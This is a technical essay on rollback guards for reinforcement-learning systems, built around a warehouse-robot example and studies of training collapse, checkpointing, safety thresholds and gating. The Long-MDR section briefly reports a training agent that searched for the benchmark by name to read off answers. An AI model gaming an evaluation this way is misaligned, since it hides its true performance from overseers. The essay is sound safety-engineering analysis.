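Suppose the monitor measures the right harm, and the guard correctly rejects a candidate and restores the incumbent. The robot stays safe only if the harm done before the rollback was tolerable (P3), the incumbent still suits the warehouse (P4), and resumed training doesn't fail the same way again (P5).

### Which collapses need a training rollback

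A deployment rollback is enough for a learner that recovers by itself, but one that is stuck needs a training rollback. The bidding agent that Kumar and colleagues studied gets stuck once nearly all its bids lose. Subtracting an estimate of the usual return makes the updates non-zero, but they still don't point reliably back towards winning bids, so the agent's starting point matters a great deal. With a standard random initialisation, most runs earned nothing at first and kept earning nothing. When the bids started around 10, the agent could learn from its returns straight away. Restoring a policy that still wins auctions lets the agent learn again, whereas further training from the collapsed policy does not.

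In *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, Zhang, Su and Li (2026) deliberately caused collapses to see how learners recover. They resumed training from each of 23 high-scoring checkpoints from a PPO training run. For a while, they flipped the sign of each advantage with a fixed probability, so many updates made good actions less likely. Then they stopped flipping signs and continued training.

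At 11 checkpoints, return fell by less than 30% of its earlier peak, and plain PPO recovered quickly. At eight, the drop was 30% to 50%. At the remaining four, it was at least 50%, and recovery was difficult and sometimes didn't happen before training ended.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a controller that cuts the learning rate by 15% when return drops sharply. It beat plain PPO on final return at 13 of the 23 checkpoints and on recovery at 12. A fair coin flipped 23 times would land heads at least 13 times about a third of the time, so this is weak support for the abstract's claim of significantly fewer late failures. The paper also contradicts itself about one severe collapse, with one passage describing the controlled run as recovering earlier and another describing the same checkpoint as never recovering.

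These experiments did not test rollback, but they suggest a rule. If the warehouse robot's output falls from 400 parcels to 320, the operator can run the incumbent while the learner tries to recover in a simulator. If it falls to 90, restoring the learner is probably better. The 30% and 50% boundaries come from one small set of simulated collapses, so they may not suit a warehouse.

The experiments also make waiting look better than it often is, because the sign flipping that caused each collapse stopped on its own. An excessive learning rate would remain a problem until someone changed it.

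### The rollback loop

A rollback restores the policy from before the failure, but it may also restore the conditions that led to the failure. If the program restores the weights, the data order and the state of the random number generator, the learner will produce much the same candidate again. New random numbers will change the shifts and updates, but the learner will still tend to fail.

The auction experiments show how strong this tendency can be. Every run with the better starting point began with the same spread of bids, so runs with different random seeds are like repeated rollbacks to that starting policy. With REINFORCE at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, all three runs improved briefly and then collapsed. At 10⁻⁶, two collapsed early and the third never earned much.

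This pattern disappeared when Kumar and colleagues replaced the function that produces the bids, which can become completely unresponsive to the weights, with a smooth one that can't. At 10⁻⁶, all three runs then kept earning high rewards. But actor-critic agents with the smooth function and a cap on each update still collapsed in two of three runs at one cap, and in all three at a looser one.

The harm from a loop depends on how likely each new attempt is to fail. If that probability is q, and the attempts are independent, the expected number of failures, including the one that has already happened, is

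1 / (1 − q).

Suppose the warehouse has 550 contacts per failure, as in the 50-shift cycle. If q is 50%, the operator should expect two failures and 1,100 contacts. If q is 90%, the expected totals rise to ten failures and 5,500 contacts, and if q is 100%, the loop never ends.

A guard can stop a loop by counting how often it has returned to each checkpoint. After a second failure from the same checkpoint, it should change a setting or alert an engineer. After a few more, it should stop training and leave the incumbent in service. The guard can also go back to an older checkpoint each time, but this only helps if the older checkpoint doesn't contain the fault.

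### What carries the fault across a rollback

The best evidence about incomplete restoration comes from the faulty critic in the auction experiments. Near one collapse, with two bids left in the episode, Kumar and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with values from simulating the rest of the auction.

| Current bid | Simulated value | Value implied by the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Just below 5 (loses) | about 10 | about 0 |
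| Just above 5 (wins) | about 15 | about −5 |

Winning was worth about 5 more than losing, but the critic estimated that it was worth about 5 less. If this critic were kept after a rollback, it would push the bids below 5 again.

Restoring an old critic might not help either. The simulated value of 10 after a losing bid shows that the policy's expected earnings from its last bid were still above zero, so it had not yet collapsed. A guard that checked return then might have accepted the policy and saved it with the faulty critic. A safer procedure would be to restore the policy, hold it fixed, and train the critic on new episodes until its estimates match the returns, then resume training the policy.

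Momentum can also carry a fault across. Suppose the optimiser updates its momentum m from each new gradient g by

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g,

and moves the weights in proportion to m. If m points towards the failure at the moment of rollback and the new gradients average zero, the next steps in that direction have sizes 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on. They add up to 9, so the stale momentum moves the restored policy as far as nine more full steps towards the failure.

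A stale optimiser can also make learning too slow. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each step by a running measure of how large recent gradients were. With its usual settings, a single gradient 100 times larger than normal shrinks the following steps by a factor of about 3.3, and the effect takes on the order of 1,000 steps to fade. Restoring the optimiser's state from the checkpoint removes both problems.

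A replay buffer is harder to judge, because accurate recordings of a bad policy are useful for learning that rushing causes contacts. But suppose the bumper sensor was disconnected for a week, and the robot rushed through 21 shifts with no recorded contacts. Any critic trained on those recordings will learn that rushing is safe, even one that the program has just restored. The operator has to delete or correct the false recordings before training resumes.

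### Faults in the settings

Sometimes every saved component is sound and the settings cause the failure. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes failures in training language models, based on experiments with one or a few graphics processors. Several involve a loss of entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible actions. When entropy is very low, the model gives nearly the same answer every time and stops finding better ones.

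| Cause | What happens | Verma's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The clip limits increases in a token's probability as tightly as decreases | Entropy falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05, typically between steps 20 and 50 | Raise the upper limit to about 0.28, reward entropy slightly or lower the learning rate |
| All answers to each problem get the same score | Every advantage is zero and learning stops, typically between steps 30 and 80 | Drop problems that are too easy or too hard, and sample more answers to each |
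| The learning rate stays at its peak | Training looks healthy for about 80 steps, then suddenly collapses | Reduce the learning rate during the run |
| GSPO runs with the clip value meant for GRPO | The loss becomes undefined on the first step | Use a clip of about 0.0003 to 0.0004 instead of 0.2 |

GSPO is a variant of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for each whole answer instead of one for each token. With the wrong clip value, it fails immediately from any checkpoint, so a guard that only restores weights would keep restoring them forever.

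A learning rate that stays too high is harder to recognise. If the guard restores the checkpoint from step 60, training may run well for another 20 steps or more before it fails again, so the rollback appears at first to have worked. Even a proper schedule can cause this problem if it sets the learning rate by step number, because restoring the old step number also restores the old, higher learning rate.

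Verma reports that measures such as entropy usually change 30 to 100 steps before reward falls, so a checkpoint saved just before the fall may already be well into the failure. He suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps, but describes his thresholds as starting points to adjust. A guard that uses such a warning should restore a checkpoint from before the warning, even if later ones earned more reward.

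A loop can also occur when nothing is wrong with the policy. In one of Verma's entries, the training and test programs format the prompt differently. Reward rises in training, but test scores fall because the model sees a format it didn't train on. A guard would reject one good candidate after another. Formatting errors that are common in tests but absent in training suggest this mismatch.

A related fault can arise because language model training often uses a fast inference engine to generate answers and a separate training engine to compute updates. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token, for example because the inference engine stores numbers less precisely. The learner then calculates its update as if a slightly different policy had written the answers. When outputs change after a speed-up, Verma advises first measuring how far the fast engine's probabilities are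 from those of a standard 16-bit version.

Restarting from an earlier checkpoint should not fix such a mismatch, because it changes the weights but not the two engines. At best, it would delay the next collapse, if the earlier policy is less sensitive to the error. This is inferred from the mechanism, not shown by experiment. A direct test would be to restart a collapsed run twice from the same checkpoint, once with the mismatch corrected and once without.

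### Long-MDR

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined a training rollback with changed settings in *Long-MDR*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter language model to answer questions about images by searching the web, with up to 75 tool calls per question. Each training step used 512 attempts, which took about 25 minutes on average to generate after step 5, so a stalled run wastes a lot of time.

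Their rule looks for a drop in entropy while the scores have stopped improving:

H̄(u − w) − H̄(u) ≥ δ_H  and  |ā(u) − ā(u − w)| ≤ δ_a

H̄(u) and ā(u) are moving averages of entropy and answer score at update u, w is the window length, and the two δs are tolerances. The rule triggers only when both conditions hold for several checks in a row. A fall in entropy alone doesn't trigger it, because a policy that has found good answers should become more certain of them.

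After a collapse, the program restored the policy and the optimiser from step 20. It then increased the reward for entropy and lowered the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. By step 25, the resumed run had recovered its entropy, moved away from its reference model more slowly and scored better in validation than the original run.

This comparison is weaker evidence about rollback than it may seem. Both runs share their first 20 steps, so the original run already shows what happened when training continued from the step-20 checkpoint with the old settings.

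| Starting point | Old settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Step-20 checkpoint | Collapsed | Improved |
| Collapsed policy | Scores stopped improving | Not tested |

The difference between the two runs suggests that the new settings helped, and that a rollback without them could well have ended in another collapse. To find out whether the rollback was necessary, Tai and colleagues would have had to apply the new settings to the collapsed policy as well. They also changed the entropy reward and the learning rate together, so the result doesn't separate their effects. With only one run under each set of settings, some of the difference may be chance.

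The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The resumed run scored 42.3% in its last validation on BrowseComp-V3, a test of research with images, with up to 75 tool calls. The reported benchmark score is 35.7%, with up to 50 tool calls and with pages containing the benchmark's answers blocked.

A published attempt from step 16 shows why the blocking matters. The agent searched for BrowseComp-V3 by name and opened pages to find the answer to its question. It isn't clear that this helped the agent, but if training rewarded the habit, the policy had already learned it by the step-20 checkpoint. Rolling back to that checkpoint would not remove the habit, because a rollback removes only what the policy learned afterward.

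### Checkpoints that have lost the ability to learn

A checkpoint can perform well and still be a poor place to resume training if its network has gradually lost the ability to learn, a problem called loss of plasticity. One sign is a growing number of dormant neurons, which are far less active on average than the rest of their layer. These neurons contribute little to the policy's choices and may receive almost no training signal that would make them useful again.

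McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, trained a simulated four-legged robot for 400 million steps, changing the friction of the ground every 20 million. With PPO and the ordinary Adam optimiser, the robot reached a high return, but its average return later collapsed to below zero. The share of dormant neurons rose throughout training, and rose faster after 200 to 300 million steps, around the time return declined.

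A guard that tests return would have accepted the policy at 150 million steps, when damage to the network was already building up. Rolling back to that checkpoint later would restore the high return, but the network would again be heading for collapse. Rolling back further may restore a network that learns better, but it discards more training. The guard can at least record the share of dormant neurons with each checkpoint, so that an engineer can see this trade-off. The PPO agents whose representations Moalla and colleagues examined pose the same problem, because their networks also deteriorated before return collapsed.

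Several existing methods restore plasticity by giving little-used neurons new random weights. This changes the network abruptly, which can itself destabilise training. Calibrated Partial Resets (CPR) instead moves each neuron's incoming weights W a small part of the way towards new random weights ξ:

W ← (1 − r)W + rξ

r = ρ · min( 1, 2 / (1 + e^(κ(u − 1))) )

It also shrinks the neuron's outgoing weights by the fraction r. The utility u measures how strongly the neuron's weights have been responding to training, and it averages 1 in each layer. The constant ρ is the largest permitted change, and κ sets how sharply the change falls as utility rises.

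With the default ρ of 0.015 and κ of 16, a neuron of average or lower utility moves 1.5% of the way. A neuron 10% above average moves 0.5%, and one 20% above average moves about 0.1%. If training changed nothing between resets, about 46 resets would replace half of a below-average neuron's original weights.

McCutcheon and colleagues defined a collapse as a fall in return of at least 8,000 lasting at least 4 million steps. CPR had no collapses in 15 runs, while every other method tested had some. With a threshold of 4,000, CPR still had none, but ordinary Adam and all the full-reset methods collapsed in more than 40% of runs. With a threshold of 10,000, two of the full-reset methods also had none, partly because a method whose return peaks low can't fall that far. CPR's true collapse rate could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence, because it was tested in only 15 runs.

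CPR may therefore help keep future checkpoints trainable. These experiments used CPR from the start, so they don't show whether it can make a network trainable again after a rollback. They also measured return, not harm. Each partial reset changes the policy slightly, so a safety guard would have to test the policy after resets as well as after ordinary updates.

### When the environment has changed

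Even a complete restoration only brings back a policy that was safe under earlier conditions. Suppose the warehouse installs new shelves that narrow several aisles. The incumbent made 1.5 contacts per shift before the change and now makes 3.4. The latest candidate, which has trained in the new layout, makes 2.4.

| Policy | Contacts in the old layout | Contacts in the new layout | Result on file |
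|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 1.5 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Candidate | not tested | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Slow hand-written policy | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The candidate exceeds the limit of 2, so the guard restores the incumbent, which adds one contact per shift. The guard follows its rule correctly, but its data on the incumbent is out of date. Testing both policies in the new layout would show that neither is acceptable. The robot then needs a third option, such as a slow hand-written policy or stopping until someone solves the problem.

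The incumbent can help reveal such a change if the guard keeps running it as well as the candidates. Its weights are fixed, so if its contact count rises by more than chance would explain, either the warehouse or the monitor has changed.

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied how repeated changes in conditions affect safety. In one task, a simulated running robot lost its front or back leg and later regained it, while its speed limit stayed the same. In another, a robotic arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug, and then repeat the sequence. The cost was the mug's tilt in degrees.

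Violations increased at the start of new tasks even though the safety rule stayed the same. CPO's violations rose sharply when the arm switched from the tap to the button, and again when the arm later returned to the button, so CPO had apparently lost the ability to do that task safely.

Coursey and colleagues proposed Safe EWC, which subtracts five times the cost from the reward. Throughout training, it also pulls the weights that mattered in earlier tasks back towards their old values. The forgetting column shows roughly what share of its reward gain on a task the agent had lost by the time it returned to that task.

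| Method | Running robot: forgetting | Running robot: total cost | Arm: success rate | Arm: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 24% | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 59% | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 18% | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

Safe EWC did well on the running robot, but on the arm much of its safety came from rarely completing the task. Costs on the arm also varied widely, with standard deviations larger than the averages for PPO and CPO. Making unsafe behaviour easier to unlearn doesn't ensure that the agent keeps its safe behaviour. A variant that gave less protection to weights associated with costly actions barely improved safety. On the running robot, its total cost was 6,294, compared with 6,423 without that change.

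CPO's second failure on the button suggests that where conditions change, the guard should store one tested policy for each known condition and restore the one that matches. By the end of the first visit to the button task, the policy had learned to push the button at a lower cost, and a guard that had saved it could have restored it when the task returned. The "last safe" policy would be one that had just trained on closing the tap. The warehouse could keep separate policies for normal weeks and for the weeks before Christmas, when the aisles are crowded.

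Coursey and colleagues didn't test stored policies, and they told the agent whenever the task changed. A real warehouse may change gradually, without anyone noticing. A library of checkpoints doesn't cover new conditions, and neither does SafeAdapt's certificate, which applies only to the original task. The Coursey study also treated safety as an average cost to keep low, so its results are weak evidence about harms that must never happen.

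### Harm done before the guard reacts

A rollback cannot undo harm that has already happened. The expected harm before the guard reacts is

H = r · D,

where r is the rate of harm under the bad policy and D is the delay until the incumbent is back in control. The delay includes the time before the next test, the test itself and the restoration. The restoration can matter too: OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours once it had begun.

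Suppose the erratic candidate makes 11 contacts per shift and the incumbent, once restored, makes 1.5. The table compares three schedules. The last column gives the total number of shifts, including the bad ones, needed to bring the average back to 2 contacts per shift.

| When the guard reacts | Delay in shifts | Contacts | Shifts until the average is back at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 30 training shifts and 20 test shifts | 50 | 550 | 950 |
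| After 20 test shifts | 20 | 220 | 380 |
| As soon as the test total exceeds 40 contacts | 4 | 44 | 76 |

The third schedule ends the test early because a candidate with more than 40 contacts can't average 2 or fewer over 20 shifts. At three shifts a day, the warehouse gets back to its average limit in less than four weeks, compared with more than ten months under the slowest schedule. If each contact only scuffs a shelf, averaging is a sensible way to account for the damage, because the incumbent's good shifts make up for the bad ones.

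The same accounting fails when a single event is unacceptable. Suppose the guard reacts only to serious accidents and restores the incumbent after k of them. At r accidents per shift, this takes k/r shifts on average, so the expected harm is

r · (k / r) = k.

A policy that causes accidents one-tenth as often takes ten times as long to detect, so the expected number of accidents before the rollback is the same. The guard rolls back only after k accidents, and k must be at least 1. Scuffing 40 shelves before a rollback may be acceptable, but the guard fails when even one accident is too many, such as a crushed hand.

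To prevent more accidents, the guard needs a signal that usually comes before them, such as a near miss. If a policy causes 100 near misses for every serious accident, and the guard reacts to the fifth near miss, the expected number of accidents before the rollback is 5/100, or 0.05, compared with 1 if the guard waits for the first accident. But the ratio may differ for a new policy. For example, a robot that drives smoothly past people but occasionally fails to detect one might cause an accident without any near misses first.

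Damage caused by the candidate can also make the restored policy unsafe. If the erratic candidate bends a wheel during its 44 contacts, the robot may steer differently than it did when the incumbent passed its test. That test is then not evidence that the incumbent is safe on the damaged robot, so someone has to repair the robot or retest the incumbent on it.

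## What the guard costs in learning speed

Each test shift takes time that the learner could have spent training. The guard also rejects some good candidates by mistake, and it can block a route to a better policy if that route passes through a worse one. An operator has to weigh these drawbacks against the progress the guard saves by stopping bad updates.

### Progress per shift

Suppose a good update adds 1 parcel per shift to the warehouse robot's output and a bad one takes away 10. Without a guard, the learner makes one update per 30 training shifts. The guard adds 20 test shifts, catches 90% of bad updates and rejects 20% of good ones. After a rejection the learner returns to the incumbent, so the cycle gains nothing. If b is the share of updates that are bad, the average progress per shift is

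without the guard: ( (1 − b) − 10b ) / 30

with the guard: ( 0.8(1 − b) − 0.1 · 10b ) / 50

| Share of bad updates | Progress without the guard | Progress with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.033 | 0.016 |
| 2% | 0.026 | 0.015 |
| 5% | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| 10% | −0.003 | 0.012 |
| 20% | −0.040 | 0.009 |

When 20% of updates are bad, 1,000 shifts of unguarded training lower the robot's output by 40 parcels per shift, while guarded training raises it by about 9. When 2% are bad, unguarded training raises output by 26 parcels per shift and guarded training by only about 15. The two learners progress equally fast when about 5.2% of updates are bad.

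This break-even point depends heavily on L, the number of parcels a bad update takes away. The guard speeds up learning when b is above 26/(26 + 47L), which is 36% for L = 1 and about 0.6% for L = 100. A learner that recovers quickly from bad updates effectively has a small L, so it gains little from a guard.

When 2% of updates are bad, nearly all the lost speed comes from the test shifts. Per cycle, wrongly rejecting good updates reduces progress by 0.196 parcels and catching bad ones prevents a loss of 0.18, so the two effects almost cancel. If the guard could test candidates without extra shifts, for instance in a simulator, progress would be 0.0255 per shift, almost the same as without a guard.

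### Using test episodes for training

Ctrl-Z uses the same schedule of 30 training and 20 test episodes, but its results only partly fit this model. The guard helped the unstable DDPG more than the steadier TD3, as the model predicts. But the model also predicts that the guard slows learning by about 40% when there are few bad updates, and TD3 showed no such slowdown.

Reusing test data probably explains much of the difference. Dasagi and colleagues add the evaluation episodes to the replay buffer, then train the networks extra times to make up for the training steps that the evaluation postponed. The robot also keeps its exploration noise during evaluation, so these episodes resemble ordinary training data. If the learner gains just as much from them, a guarded cycle does 50 episodes' worth of learning, and progress at 2% bad updates is again 0.0255 per episode. An experiment of this size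 would not detect such a small slowdown. The paper doesn't report what share of updates were bad, so its results are consistent with the model but don't test it.

PPO has no replay buffer, but it can still reuse some test data. An accepted candidate's test shifts come from exactly the policy that PPO will update next, so PPO can use them as its next training batch. This batch will slightly overstate the policy's performance, because a candidate is more likely to pass when its test shifts go well. A rejected candidate's shifts are of little use to PPO.

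Training on the test data recovers the lost learning, but it doesn't undo the parcels lost or the contacts made during the test. Dasagi and colleagues acknowledge that collecting extra evaluation data may be expensive on real robots, and suggest using stored data to evaluate policies instead.

### Large steps or small ones

A trust region needs no test episodes, but Dasagi and colleagues' objection that it also blocks large improvements has some force in the speed model. Suppose the learner takes only a fraction α of each step, so a good update gains α parcels. The mixture bound of Kakade and Langford has a possible loss that grows with the square of the step, so suppose a bad update loses 10α². With 20% bad updates, progress per unguarded cycle is

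0.8α − 2α².

The best choice is α = 0.2, which gains 0.08 parcels per cycle, or 0.0027 per shift. The guarded learner with full steps gains 0.0088 per shift, more than three times as much. If the loss shrinks only in proportion to the step, progress is −1.2α, so smaller steps only slow the decline.

However, progress per shift does not measure what happens during the tests. Over 1,000 updates, the guarded learner produces about 200 bad candidates, which work a total of 4,000 test shifts at 10 parcels per shift below the policies they came from. With α = 0.2, the largest single drop is 0.4 parcels. The faster learner may be worth its losses if a drop in output represents scuffed shelves, but small steps are preferable if it represents injuries. Even then, the CPO bound is too loose to guarantee that small steps prevent an injury.

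### Routes through a worse policy

Suppose the robot carries one parcel at a time and could learn to carry two. At first it drops parcels and has to go back for them, so output falls before it rises:

| Candidate | Parcels per shift | At least 90% of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, one parcel at a time | 400 | – |
| First attempt with two | 350 | no |
| Second | 320 | no |
| Third | 380 | yes |
| Fourth | 460 | yes |

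A guard with a 90% rule restores the learner after the first attempt. Every later attempt to carry two parcels starts with the same drop, so the robot never reaches 460. Under the speed model, the rollback would even count as catching a bad update. Ctrl-Z's threshold allows a drop of about 72 parcels when the standard deviation between shifts is 40, so it would usually accept the first attempt but not the second.

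A deployment rollback lets the learner keep practising with two parcels in a simulator while the incumbent policy runs in the warehouse. But when output has dropped to 320 parcels, nobody can tell whether it is about to recover or collapse.

*Pioneer Agent* has the strictest rule. Whenever a retrained language model scores lower than the previous version, the system immediately returns to the earlier training data and settings. It does not try to correct the decline with further changes, because its developers think accumulated fixes are the main reason repeated fine-tuning stops making progress.

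This rule slows learning little in that system because each attempt restarts from the original base model and training takes between 2 and 30 minutes, depending on the model. The system also keeps a record of failed attempts and uses it to choose later ones. When a line of attempts stops improving, the system can try a very different approach or combine the best features of separate lines. It can therefore reject a worse model and still pursue some approaches that produce worse models before better ones.

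The guard rejects many good candidates when scores are noisy. A model that is truly 1 point better, measured with a standard error of 2 points, scores lower than its predecessor 31% of the time. For models already in service, *Pioneer Agent* adds a second test on questions that the old model answered correctly. A candidate may get at most two of them wrong. If harmless retraining gives each question a 0.5% chance of a wrong answer, the candidate passes this test 92% of the time with 200 questions, but only 12% of the time with 1,000. The paper is inconsistent about whether a candidate with exactly two errors passes.

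*Pioneer Agent* improved or preserved performance in all seven test scenarios, while simple retraining reduced it by up to 43 points. The two approaches also differed in how they selected and corrected training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rollback.

### A budget for temporary decline

Conservative exploration allows temporary declines but limits their total. The idea was first worked out for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a random reward. In *Conservative Bandits* (2016), Wu, Shariff and colleagues require that after every round t,

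total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t

where μ₀ is the average reward of a known baseline option and α is the share of it that the operator is willing to give up. Before trying a promising option, the learner adds a pessimistic estimate of its reward to a pessimistic estimate of the total so far. If the result still satisfies the requirement, the learner tries the option. Otherwise it uses the baseline for that round.

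Suppose the warehouse's incumbent policy is the baseline, delivering 400 parcels per shift, and α = 10%. The robot must then average at least 360 parcels per shift, so each shift under the incumbent adds a surplus of 40. An untested candidate might deliver nothing, which would use up 360 parcels of surplus, so the robot has to work nine shifts under the incumbent before it can try the candidate once. If later evidence shows that the candidate delivers at least 300 parcels per shift, another trial uses up at most 60, or the surplus from one and a half shifts. If the evidence shows that it delivers at least 360, another trial uses up none of the surplus.

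The price appears in the bound on regret, the total reward lost compared with choosing the best option every time. With K options besides the baseline, T rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most of the order

√(KT) + K / (αμ₀)

if one ignores constants and logarithms. The first term is the usual cost of learning which option is best, and the second is the price of staying close to the baseline. With K = 10 and μ₀ = 0.5, the second term is 200 for α = 10% and 2,000 for α = 1%. The first is about 316 after 10,000 rounds and 3,162 after a million. A tight budget can thus dominate early learning, but its share of the regret shrinks as learning goes on. Wu, Shariff and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can satisfy the requirement without a price of about this size in the worst case.

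Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues extended the method to full reinforcement learning in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their algorithms compare the total expected return of all the policies used so far with what a baseline policy would have earned. With high probability, the total never falls below the required fraction of the baseline's during learning, and regret grows with time at the same rate as without the requirement. The proofs only cover problems with a finite list of states, so they don't apply to a robot with a camera.

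The same bookkeeping works for contacts. With a limit of 2 and an incumbent that makes 1.5, each shift saves half a contact, so the robot needs 18 such shifts to offset one with 11 contacts. With a rollback guard, the robot also runs the incumbent for 18 shifts, but after the 11-contact shift, while the average recovers. Saving first keeps the average within the limit throughout.

### AlphaGo Zero's gate

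Programs that learn the board game Go show how strict developers have made the guard, though some developers have dropped it. AlphaGo Zero, from the AI company DeepMind, learned by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that its best network so far played all the training games, and a new network replaced it only after winning 55% of the games between them. The original AlphaGo Zero paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), reports that each round had 25,000 training games and each test had 400 games.

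The test games added 1.6% to the number of games, compared with 67% for Ctrl-Z's evaluation episodes. The delay before a slightly better network could start producing data probably slowed learning more. The learner kept training after a failed test, so this was a deployment rollback, where "deployment" meant playing the training games.

AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues' successor to AlphaGo Zero, has no such gate. It keeps one network, updates it continually and always uses the latest weights for self-play. It beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40. This shows that a learner can reach this level without a gate, but not that dropping the gate helped, because AlphaZero also differed in other ways, such as no longer using the symmetry of the Go board.

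KataGo, a later program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), kept a gate but required a candidate to win only 100 of 200 games. The table gives the approximate probability that a candidate passes each gate.

| Candidate's true share of wins | AlphaGo Zero: 220 of 400 games | KataGo: 100 of 200 games |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | under 0.01% | 9% |
| 50% | 3% | 53% |
| 52% | 12% | 74% |
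| 55% | 52% | 93% |
| 60% | 98% | over 99% |

AlphaGo Zero's gate rejected most small improvements. KataGo's gate uses half as many evaluation games and accepts most small improvements, while still rejecting the great majority of clearly weaker networks.

*SAI* (2019), on a program for a smaller Go board, reports fast and stable learning without a gate, except perhaps in the first three or four generations. In a second run, the program saved ten networks per generation, tested each against the previous generation's network and promoted the best. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) went back to a gate that required a new network to win 55% of 400 games. The network was trained to maximise its score, but the gate counted wins, so it did not measure the training target.

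Go is an unusually forgiving task for an unguarded learner. A weak network harms nobody, and one side wins nearly every self-play game however badly both play, so the learner keeps getting informative results, unlike the bidding agent whose returns all became zero. A warehouse robot with a weak policy can cause damage, and it may stop getting informative results.

### Repairing a failed candidate

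Ctrl-Z does not try to determine why a rejected candidate failed. Dasagi and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest analysing the evaluation episodes to find the cause.

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) use the failures for training. Their policies are decision trees, which choose an action by comparing measurements such as position and speed with fixed thresholds. A verification program starts from all permitted starting states at once and calculates step by step which states the policy could reach. If the policy could reach an unsafe state, the program traces the path back to an earlier point where the policy may still be able to avoid the failure. Half of the next training episodes start from such points.

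König and colleagues compared this with an otherwise identical loop that used only ordinary starting states. On CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, they measured how many time steps the program could prove safe.

| | Before | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: average steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole: average return | 496 | 423 | 477 |
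| Mountain Car: runs with a full safety proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain Car: average return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

Counterexamples clearly sped up training on CartPole. Two rounds with them reached a level that took ten rounds without them, although return fell. Most runs ran out of memory, so none proved the full 200 steps safe. The advantage on Mountain Car is less certain. In 15 pairs of runs, only one of the two methods obtained a proof, and in 11 of those pairs it was VESPA. If both methods were equally likely to be the one that succeeded, VESPA would still win at least 11 of the 15 about 6% of the time. Most of the improvement on both tasks also occurred without counterexamples, through further training and repeated verification.

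VESPA still includes a guard that rolls back a repair whenever the retrained policy verifies worse than the old one. Its tests need no episodes and can reveal failures that episodes would almost never show. For example, one CartPole policy with nearly perfect return failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. However, the method requires an exact model of the environment, and the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of measurements.

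The warehouse has no such model, but its operator could use the same idea. If a rejected candidate made 44 contacts, the learner could start simulator episodes a few seconds before each one. The shifts that revealed the candidate's faults would then also help correct the next candidate.

### The delay after GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra gives a rough idea of how long one refused candidate can delay a release. Bloomberg (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the decision in late September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. The delay for users was shorter than that, because GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October.

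Meanwhile, GPT-6 Astra remained the current model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Users missed some of that improvement during the delay, but the figures don't show how much of it GPT-6.1 Astra would already have provided.

The refusal may not account for the whole delay. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems and, according to Bloomberg, resumed only after cutting off their internet access. If OpenAI developed GPT-6.2 Astra from the refused model, it spent the two months repairing that model. If it went back to an earlier checkpoint, some of the time also went to repeating training.

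### Setting the balance

The operator can spend fewer shifts on testing by testing less often. Suppose the guard runs its 20 test shifts after every m updates and discards all m if the resulting policy fails. Suppose it still rejects 90% of the groups that contain a bad update and 20% of the others. Progress per shift is then as follows:

| Updates per test | 2% of updates bad | 20% of updates bad |
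|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.003 |
| No tests | 0.026 | −0.040 |

A stable learner progresses faster when it is tested after every fifth update, but an unstable one should be tested after each. Testing less often also lets a bad policy act for longer. If the first of five updates is bad, the robot works another 120 training shifts before the test begins. An operator who worries about harm may therefore need to test more often than the schedule that gives the fastest learning.

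The threshold matters in a different way. The next table applies three thresholds to the same 20-shift test, with a test after every update.

| Threshold | Bad updates caught | Good updates rejected | Progress, 2% bad | Progress, 20% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 70% | 5% | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| Medium | 90% | 20% | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Strict | 97% | 40% | 0.012 | 0.008 |

With an unstable learner, learning is only about 5% slower (before rounding) under the strict threshold than under the medium one, and the guard accepts 6 bad updates per 1,000 instead of 20. That tradeoff is worthwhile for a robot that works around people. With a stable learner, the same change reduces learning speed by about a quarter and prevents only about 1.4 bad acceptances per 1,000 updates.

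An operator who tolerates a temporary decline should limit how long it can last, for example by setting a number of attempts. Suppose the operator lets the learner continue in a simulator for five cycles after output falls. If 2% of updates are bad, ordinary guarded training would have gained about 4 parcels in that time. If a successful new method, such as carrying two parcels, gains 60, then waiting gains more on average when more than about one decline in 16 leads to such a method. The operator can keep the incumbent policy running in the warehouse throughout, and roll the learner back if output hasn't recovered after the fifth cycle.
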